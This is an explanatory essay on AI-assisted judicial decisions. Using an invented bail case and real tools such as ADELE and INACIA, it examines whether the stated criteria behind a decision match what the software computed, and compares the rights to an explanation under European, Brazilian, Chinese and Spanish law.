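# Checking the stated criteria behind AI-assisted court decisions

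## What has to match what when a court uses AI

An AI-assisted judicial decision is a ruling by a human judge who used an AI system's output on the facts, the law or the wording of the judgment. Courts have adopted these systems largely to cut costs and work through backlogs. Most of the software gives the judge a number, a list of earlier cases or a draft, and the judge decides and signs. The people affected usually get some account of the grounds from the court, the software's supplier or the software's own output. The factors, rules or legal authorities in that account are the stated criteria. Reading the judgment will not show whether these criteria actually determined the decision.

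### Where AI enters a case

The main uses of AI in court differ in what they leave behind for anyone checking them. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) gives a working example or a pilot of each.

One use is the risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Sweden uses OxRec to estimate the risk that prison inmates will reoffend. Another use is outcome prediction, where software such as ADELE, a pilot tool for Italian and Bulgarian judges, estimates how a court will rule on a request. In both cases the output is very short, often a single word or figure, and any reasons for it must come from elsewhere.

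Search and summary tools work earlier in the case. Germany's OLGA sorts cases into categories, extracts basic data about them and finds particular information across thousands of files. The judgment may never mention such a tool, even though it influences what the judge reads. ADELE also has a search function, which follows an explicit rule. It looks for decisions that cite the same combination of two or more legal provisions as the open document, then ranks them by similarity of text. The judge may therefore never see a precedent that doesn't cite that combination.

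Drafting is the newest of these uses. In a pilot at the District Court of Rotterdam, language models (systems that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT) help judges write verdicts in criminal cases. The models produce reasons in fluent legal prose, so readers can easily assume that those reasons explain the result.

### A bail case

An invented case helps to separate things that people easily confuse. Prosecutors have charged Pavel Dorn, aged 23, with burglary, and a court must decide whether he awaits trial at home or in custody. He has missed two court hearings and has one other charge pending. A clerk enters his details into a risk tool, which returns a score of 8 out of 10, labelled "high risk". The court's drafting assistant, a language model, then proposes two paragraphs of reasons that cite article 12 of the bail statute, which is also invented. The judge edits the paragraphs,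 refuses bail and signs the decision.

There are now three things to compare, and the first is what the system computed. Suppose the tool used Dorn's postcode and gave it more weight than his missed hearings. If his address had been across the river and everything else had been the same, the tool would have returned 5.

The supplier, or the system's own output, also describes that computation. The supplier's leaflet lists missed hearings, pending charges and age, but leaves out the postcode. A line under the score reads "main reason: two missed hearings".

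Finally, the judge writes in the judgment that Dorn has twice failed to attend and is likely to do so again, that article 12 therefore permits detention, and that the risk score supports this conclusion.

The computation can differ from the supplier's statement, as it does in Dorn's case. Comparing documents will not reveal the mismatch, because the leaflet, the line under the score and the judgment all agree. Somebody has to examine the system, for example by running it again with a different postcode or by obtaining the formula. The same problem arises with the drafting assistant's use of law. It cited article 12, but perhaps it would have proposed detention whatever article the clerk had given it.

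The judgment can also fail to match the supplier's statement. If the judge had written that the score reflected Dorn's history of violence, a lawyer could have quickly shown the error from the leaflet, which lists no such factor. A judge who misdescribes the part the score played is harder to catch. She may have seen the 8, stopped thinking, and afterwards written that the score merely supported a view she had formed on her own. Experiments on the risk tool would not reveal this. A checker would need drafts, logs and some record of what she saw and when.

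Either mismatch can occur without the other. A supplier may describe its tool accurately to a judge who then misreports it, or a judge may faithfully copy a description that was already wrong. If the judge in Dorn's case copied the description faithfully, Dorn's lawyer will find nothing wrong in the paperwork, even though the postcode raised the score from 5 to 8.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

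The vocabulary for the gap between computation and statement comes from explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to account for what AI systems do. A faithful explanation accurately reflects what made the system produce its output. A plausible explanation seems reasonable to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. (The literature is untidy here. Metikoš and van Domselaar find the same idea under the names correctness, reliability, accuracy, sincerity and fidelity.)

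The line under Dorn's score is plausible but unfaithful. Judges expect a tool of this kind to count missed hearings. "Main reason: postcode" would have been closer to the truth, but most judges would have thought it a poor reason to detain anyone. A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful, since it may sound right because it repeats what the reader already believed about bail.

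Faithfulness is different from correctness. A tool can rely on a bad criterion and report it faithfully, which at least lets the defendant challenge it. A tool can also make accurate predictions but give explanations that barely reflect how it made them. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and measuring it requires its own definitions.

### General and specific explanations

Explanations also differ in scope. A general explanation describes how a system works overall, including its inputs and outputs, how its makers tested it and how often it errs. A court could publish one before any case arrives. A specific explanation describes how the system reached one particular output, so it can only be given after the system has produced that output.

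ADELE (Analytics for Decision of Legal Cases) offers the general kind. An EU-funded consortium under the University of Bologna built the tool for disputes over value added tax, trademarks and patents. *Final Version of the Pilot Tool* (Konstantinov, Bozhanova and Kachoreva, 2023) describes the prediction function. The user types in what a party is asking for, adds one or more supporting claims and, if desired, arguments for each claim, then clicks a button. A message box shows whether the tool predicts "uphold" or "reject". The models were trained on court decisions that legal experts had annotated, and the tool's database holds 855 such decisions from the two countries.

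A litigant could use that information to object that a few hundred decisions are a weak basis, or that hers is an unusual kind of tax dispute. But if she enters three claims and the software returns "reject", she can't learn from the description which claim led to that result, or whether the software gave any weight to the argument she thought decisive. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that ADELE cannot explain how a specific prediction came about.

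ADELE is better evidence of what a prediction tool can explain than of what courts do every day, because its effect on real cases is unclear. According to ADELE's website, the developers showed a demonstration version to judges at test events in Italy and Bulgaria and launched the final version in April 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Decision-Making and Fundamental Rights*, by Artigot Golobardes, Brozzetti and colleagues, reports that the largest doubts in the project's evaluation concerned outcome prediction. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), a list of court AI tools from a Council of Europe resource centre, still describes ADELE as a "Pilot/Beta version".

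The usual example for specific explanations is INACIA, from Brazil. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe it as selecting cases for judicial review, but its developers, Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues (2024, *INACIA*), built it for the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU). The TCU is an audit institution that supports the National Congress by overseeing the federal budget, though it also issues rulings and can impose administrative sanctions. INACIA reads complaints about the misuse of federal funds and drafts an "instruction", the document in which a TCU auditor sets out the facts, the legal basis and a proposed ruling. The auditor remains responsible for the proposal, and a panel gives the final ruling. The TCU's AI-assisted rulings are therefore not strictly judicial decisions, but their explanations raise the same difficulty as a court's would.

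One sample from the proof of concept concerns a complaint about an electronic auction run by IBAMA, Brazil's environmental agency. INACIA had to decide whether the complaint met the public-interest test. Its output lists the alleged irregularities, including that the agency accepted a bidder without the bankruptcy certificate that the call for bids required. It then links them to the TCU's manual on complaints, on the ground that, if true, they could mean a loss of public money or an undue restriction of competition. It ends with "Admissible: Yes". This output is far more useful to a party than anything ADELE provides, because a party can answer it, for instance by producing the certificate.

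Whether the text is faithful depends on how it is produced, and INACIA produces its texts in more than one way. To assess the merits of a complaint, the language model first classifies each allegation as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive. It then sorts the whole case into the same three classes, and is instructed to write a paragraph explaining the decision before giving it. Reasoning that a language model writes step by step before its answer is called chain of thought. This order is mildly encouraging because the answer can draw on the text, although nothing in the design forces it to.

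For urgency, the question of whether the TCU must act before a contract takes effect, the developers chose a different arrangement. Keyword searches and the language model establish whether there is already a signed or active contract, and whether some event has delayed or cancelled the contracting. Ordinary program code with fixed rules then accepts or rejects the claim of urgency, and the language model writes an explanation from the result and the rules. The explanation comes after the decision, but it is much easier to check than under the other arrangement, because the rules exist outside the language model and anyone with the code can compare the text with them. The language model may still misread a document, but an auditor can check its reading against the same document.

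Pereira and colleagues argue that an auditor can follow INACIA's reasoning to understand its decisions, even when those decisions are wrong. But their experiments measured how closely its recommendations resembled those of human auditors in past cases. The average score was a modest 0.429, where 1 is full agreement. Even a higher score would not have proved their claim, because a system's recommendations can match the auditors' for reasons missing from its explanations.

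### Disclosure and verification

ADELE's general description and INACIA's paragraph are both forms of disclosure, because they give the reader a statement of the criteria. Verification means also comparing that statement with what the system did. A right to an explanation legally entitles the affected person to learn how an automated or AI-assisted decision came about. On its face, it is a right to disclosure.

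Dorn had a general explanation in the leaflet, a specific one under the score, and a reasoned judgment. Either the formula or a chance to run the tool again with another postcode would have helped him, but a second leaflet from the same supplier would not. A supplier can easily provide a long and courteous explanation without offering the formula or another run.

### Why nobody can simply read the model

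With some systems, but not all, an expert could skip all this and look up the criteria in the system itself. If Dorn's risk tool were a table that gave two points for each missed hearing and one for each pending charge, his lawyer could add up the points. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation.

Many current systems, including all large language models, are neural networks. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, using weights it learned from data. Anyone who has the file can inspect the weights, but there may be millions or billions of them, and there may be no single weight that stands for "missed hearings" or "article 12". Metikoš and van Domselaar add that a model may rely on correlations that make no intuitive sense to a person, and may treat two similar cases very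 differently. They also note that some systems keep adapting while in use, so the logic someone finds in March may be gone by June. Older systems of explicit rules can also be unreadable if the decision tree is large enough.

Researchers therefore often probe a model from outside. In a method called LIME, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records how the output changes. She then fits a simple model to those results to see which features mattered most. For Dorn, she would enter a few hundred slightly altered versions of his case, making him a little older in some, adding a missed hearing in others, and moving his home across the river in others.

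The result describes how the model behaves in cases close to Dorn's, and may not hold for another defendant or for the model as a whole. Several explanations can also fit the same opaque model and contradict one another, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. If people in Dorn's postcode also tend to miss more hearings, one analysis may identify the postcode as the main factor and another the missed hearings, and both will look plausible. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Metikoš and van Domselaar cite, prefers to call such results approximations. Babic and Cohen, two harsher critics in the same discussion, call them "fool's gold". Metikoš and van Domselaar are less dismissive, noting that the methods vary in faithfulness and that the field is advancing. Still, if a LIME chart shows missed hearings as the main factor, someone has to test that claim just as they would test the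 supplier's leaflet.

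## What the law entitles a litigant to be told

Dorn's lawyer suspects the postcode played a part and wants an official answer. Whether a legal rule can get her one depends on who must provide the information, what triggers the duty, what the answer must contain, whether a false answer breaches the rule, and whether anyone may check the answer against the system. In Europe she can try courts' general duty to give reasons, then data protection law, then the EU's newer law on AI. The people who drafted these rules were addressing different problems, and few of them were thinking of judges who use computer-generated scores.

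### The duty to give reasons

The oldest of these entitlements has nothing to do with software. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing to anyone who faces a criminal charge or whose civil rights a court is deciding. The article contains no reference to reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg derives from it a right to a reasoned judgment. The deciding court owes the reasons in every such case, and nobody has to request them. (Strictly, Dorn's bail hearing comes under Article 5, on liberty, where the Strasbourg court looks for "relevant and sufficient" grounds for detention. Article 6 would govern his trial and sentence.)

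Judges must address the arguments that could decide the outcome, but may pass over the rest. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach because a Spanish court had never answered a tenant's argument that the claim against him was brought too late. An appeal court can often satisfy the duty to give reasons by endorsing those of the lower court. At the European level, the duty does not require the reasons to be accurate. Some countries, including Brazil, require more.

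None of this requires a judge to mention a tool. If the judge in Dorn's case had left out the score and relied on the two missed hearings, she would still have given reasons. An appeal court would look for gaps and contradictions in the judgment and the file, and would have no reason to open the drafting assistant's logs.

A lawyer can improve her position by challenging the tool. If she argues at sentencing that the score depends on a postcode and so cannot support custody, the judge has to respond, provided the score matters to the outcome. But she can only make this argument if she already knows about the postcode.

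Article 6 also guarantees adversarial proceedings, so each side must be able to see and answer whatever anyone submits to influence the court. This rule fairly clearly covers a risk score in the file. It is less clear whether it covers a ranking of precedents on the judge's screen, because courts treat their own research and drafts as part of their deliberations. The right to see a score also may not include the right to see its formula. In the United States, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a score calculated with a secret formula in *State v. Loomis*.

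### Data protection law and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses the software more directly. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process the personal data. The right applies to the decisions described in Article 22, which are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects.

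The word "solely" excludes most of what courts do with AI. Dorn's judge, for example, read the file, edited two paragraphs and signed. EU data protection authorities do not accept token human involvement. They look for a person with the authority and competence to change the result, and a judge normally has both. A litigant could argue that a judge who never departs from the score is no longer making the decision, but would need evidence from many cases to show it.

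The EU's highest court relaxed the requirement somewhat in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained the logic behind the score, because the bank did not know it and SCHUFA would not have had to disclose it.

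The same reasoning could apply to a score that a family court receives from an outside agency, although a credit score differs from evidence in court. The litigant would then have to establish that the judge drew strongly on the score, and the judgment may not accurately reflect the judge's thinking.

Dorn cannot rely on the GDPR at all, because it does not cover criminal proceedings. A separate EU directive (2016/680) governs personal data there, and its right of access, unlike the GDPR's, does not cover the "logic involved". Civil litigants cannot make the usual complaint to a regulator, because Article 55(3) of the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity.

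### "Actually applied"

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, made much clearer what the right requires where it applies. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this inadequate. The agency added nothing, Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK challenged their refusal in the city's administrative court.

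The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had led to the opposite result. This apparent mismatch between what the company stated and what its system did was a worse problem than the brevity of the information.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum that the agency should give CK. It included the personal data used in her score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after. CK could use the formula to recompute her score and the list to see whether the agency had treated other people consistently.

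The Vienna court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine that the decision was actually based on it. It reasoned that unless recipients could check this, the right to the information would be useless, because any controller could supply incorrect information.

The Court of Justice held that a person may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a controller that describes a procedure it did not use has not complied, however sensible the description sounds. The explanation must therefore be faithful, although the court did not specify how faithful. If the Vienna court establishes that the two results differed, the agency must also explain the difference.

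The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either. This is reasonable for a layperson like CK, but awkward for anyone who wants to check the agency's account, since the expert's list included such a formula. The Court of Justice neither forbade nor required controllers to supply the formula alongside a plain explanation.

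The judges suggested, as an example of a sufficient explanation, telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For Dorn's tool, this counterfactual information might read, "With an address across the river, your score would have been 5." A layperson can understand such a short sentence, and anyone with access to the tool can test it.

The weakness is that the controller chooses which variations to report. Dorn's supplier could truthfully report that one fewer missed hearing would have lowered the score to 7, and not mention the address. The ruling gives some protection, because the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the English judgment lacks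 those words, and the press release is not binding. Even so, a list of inputs alone would not be enough, because it would not explain the principles the controller applied to them.

The Court of Justice did not expressly answer whether CK herself must be able to verify the explanation. It combined the Vienna court's question on this point with two others and reworded all three as a single question about how full the explanation must be. It did confirm that the opening words of Article 15(1) allow people to check the accuracy of their personal data. CK can therefore check that the agency has her date of birth right, but this check would not show her how the agency used it.

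The right is meant to let people contest decisions effectively, and under recital 63 of the GDPR, access should let people "verify" that processing is lawful. A litigant could argue from both points for a personal right to the expert's whole list, but the insistence on concise explanations makes that right hard to read into the ruling.

The ruling is firmer on trade secrets. A controller that believes disclosure would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and may order full or partial disclosure. The Court of Justice held that EU law precludes a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The six-month list of scores would have to go through this procedure because it contains other people's data.

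A secrecy claim therefore puts the material before someone who could compare it with what the person has been told. The Vienna court had asked whether the reviewing body should also verify the accuracy of the controller's information, but the EU Court of Justice answered only on the weighing of interests. A controller that claims no secret and gives a plausible but inaccurate account does not trigger the procedure.

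### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI from 2024, omits the word "solely". Article 86 gives a right to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, reproduces the definition of a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority". The definition expressly includes public authorities, so a court can be a deployer.

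The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Dorn could use this to learn whether the judge saw the score before or after forming a view, and what she took from it. It is less certain that he could learn what part the postcode played in the score. Article 86 has no phrase like "the logic involved", and a court might think it could explain the tool's role without explaining how the tool arrived at 8.

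Article 86 also does not expressly require the explanation to be true of the system, though it would be odd to call a false explanation meaningful after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. It contains no procedure for checking whether the explanation is true. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator under the Act, but Article 74(8) prevents such authorities from interfering with courts' judicial work. Article 86 also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, or where EU or national law lawfully restricts it.

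Much depends on which court tools count as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to help a judicial authority "in researching and interpreting facts and the law and in applying the law" to the case before it. Dorn's drafting assistant fits this description well. The repeated "and" makes search tools harder to classify, because a supplier can argue that its product only finds documents and never applies law to facts. Recital 61 excludes purely administrative help, such as anonymising judgments. Reoffending scores can also fall under point 6, on law enforcement, which extends to authorities that carry out criminal penalties. Sweden's use of OxRec in prisons probably falls under point 6.

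Under Article 6(3), a supplier whose product is on the list can take it out of the high-risk class if the product poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome. This exemption covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A supplier could present a case summary as preparation and a rewritten draft as improvement, even though a summary that omits a defence witness can change a case more than a score does.

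Risk scores cannot qualify for this exemption, because a system that profiles people always remains high-risk. For any other system, the supplier makes the first assessment itself. It must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, kept these duties but shortened the database entry. Among other items, it deleted the supplier's short summary of why the system is not high-risk, which would have been useful to a litigant who wanted to know why she had no right to an explanation.

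Going by its wording, the same regulation did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, so that right has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date. The regulation entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, a postponement that covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95.

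A court could still resist a request by arguing that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that gives Annex III systems that status, Article 6(2), is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until then. The litigant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have included the article in the postponement if they had wanted to defer it.

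Article 111(2) is the more serious obstacle. As amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, it exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in service when Chapter III starts to apply, unless the systems later undergo significant design changes. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a court could buy an unchanged product in 2029 and still be exempt. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

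Read literally, the exemption would release a court from Article 86 until 2030 for any tool it uses now and leaves unchanged. The argument against this reading is that the exemption exists mainly to spare suppliers a redesign, and a judge can explain what part a tool played without one. Article 86 will already apply when a litigant makes a request in autumn 2026, but she should expect a dispute over whether the exemption covers the court's tool.

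Article 50(4) of the Act also obliges deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A judge who edits and signs an AI-drafted judgment will usually satisfy both conditions, so the exemption will usually apply.

### Brazil's "criteria and procedures"

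Brazil's data protection law, Law 13,709 of 2018, has the wording closest to a right to know the criteria. Under Article 20, a person may request review of a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects her interests. The controller must, on request, give clear and adequate information about the "criteria and procedures" used for the decision. A list of criteria that the system ignored should not meet this duty, because it covers the criteria actually used.

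The article otherwise has familiar limits. It applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't cover those that a machine drafts and an auditor or judge signs, as with INACIA at the Federal Court of Accounts. The law also excludes data processing done exclusively for criminal investigation and prosecution, so someone in Dorn's position in Brazil could face the same gap.

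The controller may withhold commercial and industrial secrets. If it does, the national data protection authority may audit the processing for discriminatory aspects. This clause unusually links a refusal to explain with a power to examine the system, but the authority doesn't have to audit, and the audit covers only discrimination. An audit might show that Dorn's tool disadvantages poor districts without anyone checking whether the supplier's leaflet was accurate. A controller that answers the request with a false list hasn't withheld anything, so the authority has no ground to audit it under this clause.

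The ordinary duty to give reasons is stricter in Brazil than under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Article 489 of the Code of Civil Procedure treats a judgment as unreasoned if, for example, it cites a statute without explaining its connection with the case, or gives reasons that would justify any other decision. Generic paragraphs from a language model could fail this test on their text alone, but a paragraph tailored to the case would pass even if it had no influence on the result.

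Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, regulates court AI directly. It bars tools that support judicial decisions by predicting reoffending from personality traits or behaviour, which would probably exclude Dorn's. Among permitted uses, it classes applying legal rules to concrete facts as high-risk, and producing supporting text for judgments as low-risk if the judge supervises it and settles the final version. Its principles include explainability as far as technically possible.

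Under the resolution, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it in the decision. The court's internal system must still record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. An auditor may therefore find evidence of AI use in a case where the litigant was not told about it.

### China and Spain

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) obliges anyone who uses personal data for automated decisions to make the process transparent and the results fair. If such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights, she can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. The word "only" limits just the right of refusal, which leaves some room to argue that the right to an explanation covers assisted decisions too. The article does not define what an explanation must contain.

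China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI in December 2022. They confine AI to an assisting role and call for court AI systems with inference logic that the responsible bodies can review in an explainable, testable and verifiable way. Courts and developers should also describe a product's functions, performance and limits in terms that users can understand. The opinions address testing more directly than the other instruments here, but they are a policy document for the courts, and a party who wanted to run a test herself would find it hard to base a claim on them.

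In Spain, Instruction 2/2026 of the General Council of the Judiciary, the judges' governing body, requires judges to keep effective control when they use AI, review its drafts personally, and take full responsibility for the decision. A litigant who wants to know the grounds for a decision still relies on the reasoned judgment that Article 120.3 of the Spanish constitution guarantees. Colombia's Constitutional Court asked for more openness in ruling T-323 of 2024, where it expected judges to disclose how they use AI tools.

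### What the explicit rights leave out

In *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function*, Metikoš, Iglesias Keller, Qiao and colleagues (2026) sorted the functions of judicial AI tools in the EU, Brazil and China from ancillary to impactful, and compared how fair-trial standards, data protection law and AI regulation would require courts to explain each one. They found that fair-trial standards are the broadest basis for a right to an explanation but leave its scope and content unclear. The explicit rights in data protection and AI law apply to some of the AI systems courts use, but often exclude influential ones.

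A litigant's rights to information about AI work best for decisions that a machine takes alone, which courts rarely allow. They are weaker for the ways courts already use AI. A predictor like ADELE may shift a judge's view of a tax claim, but the GDPR right does not apply because the judge takes the decision. A search tool can keep a helpful precedent off the first page of results, and its supplier can describe the tool's work as preparatory. A drafting assistant may settle which article a judgment cites, and in Brazil the judge need not mention using it.

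Metikoš and colleagues also found little guidance on what an explanation must contain. A supplier that accepts its duty to Dorn could offer a list of factors, their weights, a sentence on how a different postcode would have affected the result, or a LIME chart. In Dun & Bradstreet, the court favoured brief explanations and approved of counterfactual ones. This is more guidance than the statutes give, but it leaves the initial choice to the controller. The dissertation *Enabling contestation* adds that concerns about integrity and safety, and the business interests of outside developers, could block disclosure even where a right to it exists.

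On the five points that matter to Dorn's lawyer, the sources compare as follows.

| Source | Who owes the information | Trigger | What they must tell | Must it be true of the system? | Who may check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6, European Convention on Human Rights | The deciding court | Any ruling on civil rights or a criminal charge | Reasons on the arguments that could decide the case | No such requirement; the duty concerns the judgment | Appeal courts and the Strasbourg court, from the judgment and file |
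| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The controller, which may be an outside scoring agency | A request about a solely automated decision, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | The procedure and principles behind the result, briefly and intelligibly | Yes: those "actually applied" | A competent authority or court, though data protection authorities cannot supervise judicial work; the person's own right to verify is unsettled |
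| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, such as a court | A request about a decision that uses output from a high-risk Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Implied at most, by "meaningful" | The article has no checking procedure; regulators may not interfere with judicial work |
| Brazil, data protection law, Article 20 | The controller | A request about a solely automated decision | The criteria and procedures used | Yes, by implication | The national authority may audit for discrimination if the controller pleads secrecy |
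| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | The courts | Use of AI in court work | Explanations where technically possible; mention of generative drafting is optional | Implied by the principle of explainability | Auditors, with the help of automatic internal records |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Whoever processes the data | A request about an automated decision with a major effect | An explanation of undefined content | Implied by the duty of transparency | The article gives the person no means of checking |
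| China, Supreme People's Court opinions of 2022 | Courts and developers | Use of AI systems in courts | Functions, performance and limits | Yes, in aim: the logic should be testable and verifiable | The responsible bodies |
| Spain, Instruction 2/2026 | The judge, through the ordinary duty to give reasons | Any judgment | The grounds of the decision | No such requirement in the duty to give reasons | Appeal courts, from the judgment and file |

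## Whether the stated criteria must match what the system did

Suppose Dorn's lawyer gets her second run of the risk tool, confirms that the postcode raised his score, and takes this to the appeal court. The prosecutor replies that it changes nothing, because Dorn did miss two hearings, article 12 permits detention on that ground, and the judge gave that as the reason. He argues that if the reasons in the judgment are true and sufficient, it doesn't matter how the software worked, just as it wouldn't matter if the judge had slept badly.

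If he is right, much of the checking in this field is wasted effort. Otherwise, it is still unsettled how closely the stated criteria must match what the system did, and for whose benefit.

### A judgment as a public justification

The prosecutor's position has a long history. In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a US federal judge in Texas, admitted that he waited for a hunch about the right result and worked out the reasons afterwards. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom made such admissions less troubling in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) by distinguishing how a judge reaches a result from how she justifies it. Similarly, a mathematical proof is no worse because the mathematician first guessed the theorem in a dream. On this account, an appeal court should ask whether the facts are true, whether the law covers them and whether the result follows.

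John Zerilli and colleagues applied the argument to AI in 2019. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the group sees a double standard in demanding that software reveal its true workings, because a judge's upbringing or mood may shape her ruling without appearing in it. Litigants contest the reasons the judge gives, so Zerilli and colleagues think that methods that probe a model from outside, such as LIME, are good enough for arguments in court. The legal scholar Miao proposes a similar test, under which a person should learn as much about an AI system's decision as she would have if a human had made it alone.

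Justifications may also help the people affected by a decision. Even if "Main reason: two missed hearings" were true, it would not explain to Dorn why a missed hearing should count against someone who was in hospital that day. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that justifications help people judge whether their own result and the whole system are acceptable, and so choose a suitable way of contesting them. They also want these justifications to be open to challenge.

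But good reasons often leave the judge a choice. Article 12 permits detention but does not require it. Suppose a second defendant has the same age, record and charge as Dorn but lives across the river. The tool gives him a 5, and the same judge releases him, writing that two missed hearings do not make detention necessary. Both judgments would probably survive an appeal, yet the difference between them comes from the defendants' postcodes, which the judge doesn't mention in either one.

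A defender of the prosecutor's view can answer that unequal treatment is a separate wrong with its own remedies, such as a discrimination claim supported by statistics from many cases. That answer is reasonable for a campaign group that has a data set and two years to pursue a claim, but it does little to help a man who is in custody now.

The prosecutor's argument also has a problem on its own terms, because the judge wrote that the risk score supported her conclusion, which makes the score one of her public reasons. She presented the score of 8 as confirming what the missed hearings suggest, but part of it came from an address. Anyone who reviews the judgment on its merits has to check whether the score does confirm this, and needs an accurate account of the tool to do so. The prosecutor's argument works best where the judgment doesn't rely on the tool at all. Unfortunately, this gives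 a judge who has relied on a score a reason to leave it out of the judgment.

### Testing the comparison with human judges

Legal scholars have long argued about whether judges must be honest about their reasons. David Shapiro argued in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) that the duty to give reasons restrains judges only if they must believe the reasons they give. Otherwise a judge could decide as she liked and then pick whichever argument would survive an appeal. So even for human judges, many lawyers do not accept that an adequate justification is enough if the judge does not believe it.

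Candour is still a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A candid judge reports what she believes moved her, but she may be mistaken. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. A judge deciding bail, unlike a shopper, hears opposing arguments and expects an appeal, so we can't infer from the experiment how often judges misreport their motives. But it does show that a sincere account can be plausible and unfaithful, like the line under Dorn's score.

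Zerilli and colleagues are therefore right about people, but the comparison is a weaker reason to excuse software. Anyone with access to the risk tool can change Dorn's address and rerun it in a minute, while nobody can have his judge decide the case afresh with a different address. It isn't unfair to require this test of the tool even though the judge can't be tested the same way. Zerilli and colleagues would have a stronger objection to a demand to explain every weight in a neural network, but checking one stated factor is a much smaller demand.

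The number of people affected matters too. Courts save money with a tool by using it widely, and Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that its errors then reach many litigants at once. A judge's unacknowledged bias against one district affects the cases she hears, but if a supplier builds the same bias into a score, it affects defendants wherever courts use the product. Those defendants all receive the same leaflet, which doesn't mention the bias.

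### Arguing against the wrong factor

Litigants have a more practical reason to want the truth. Suppose Dorn's lawyer believes the line under the score. She spends two days getting hospital records that show he had a good excuse for one of the missed hearings, and the clerk corrects the entry. The score drops by only one point, and Dorn stays in custody without anyone having raised the address.

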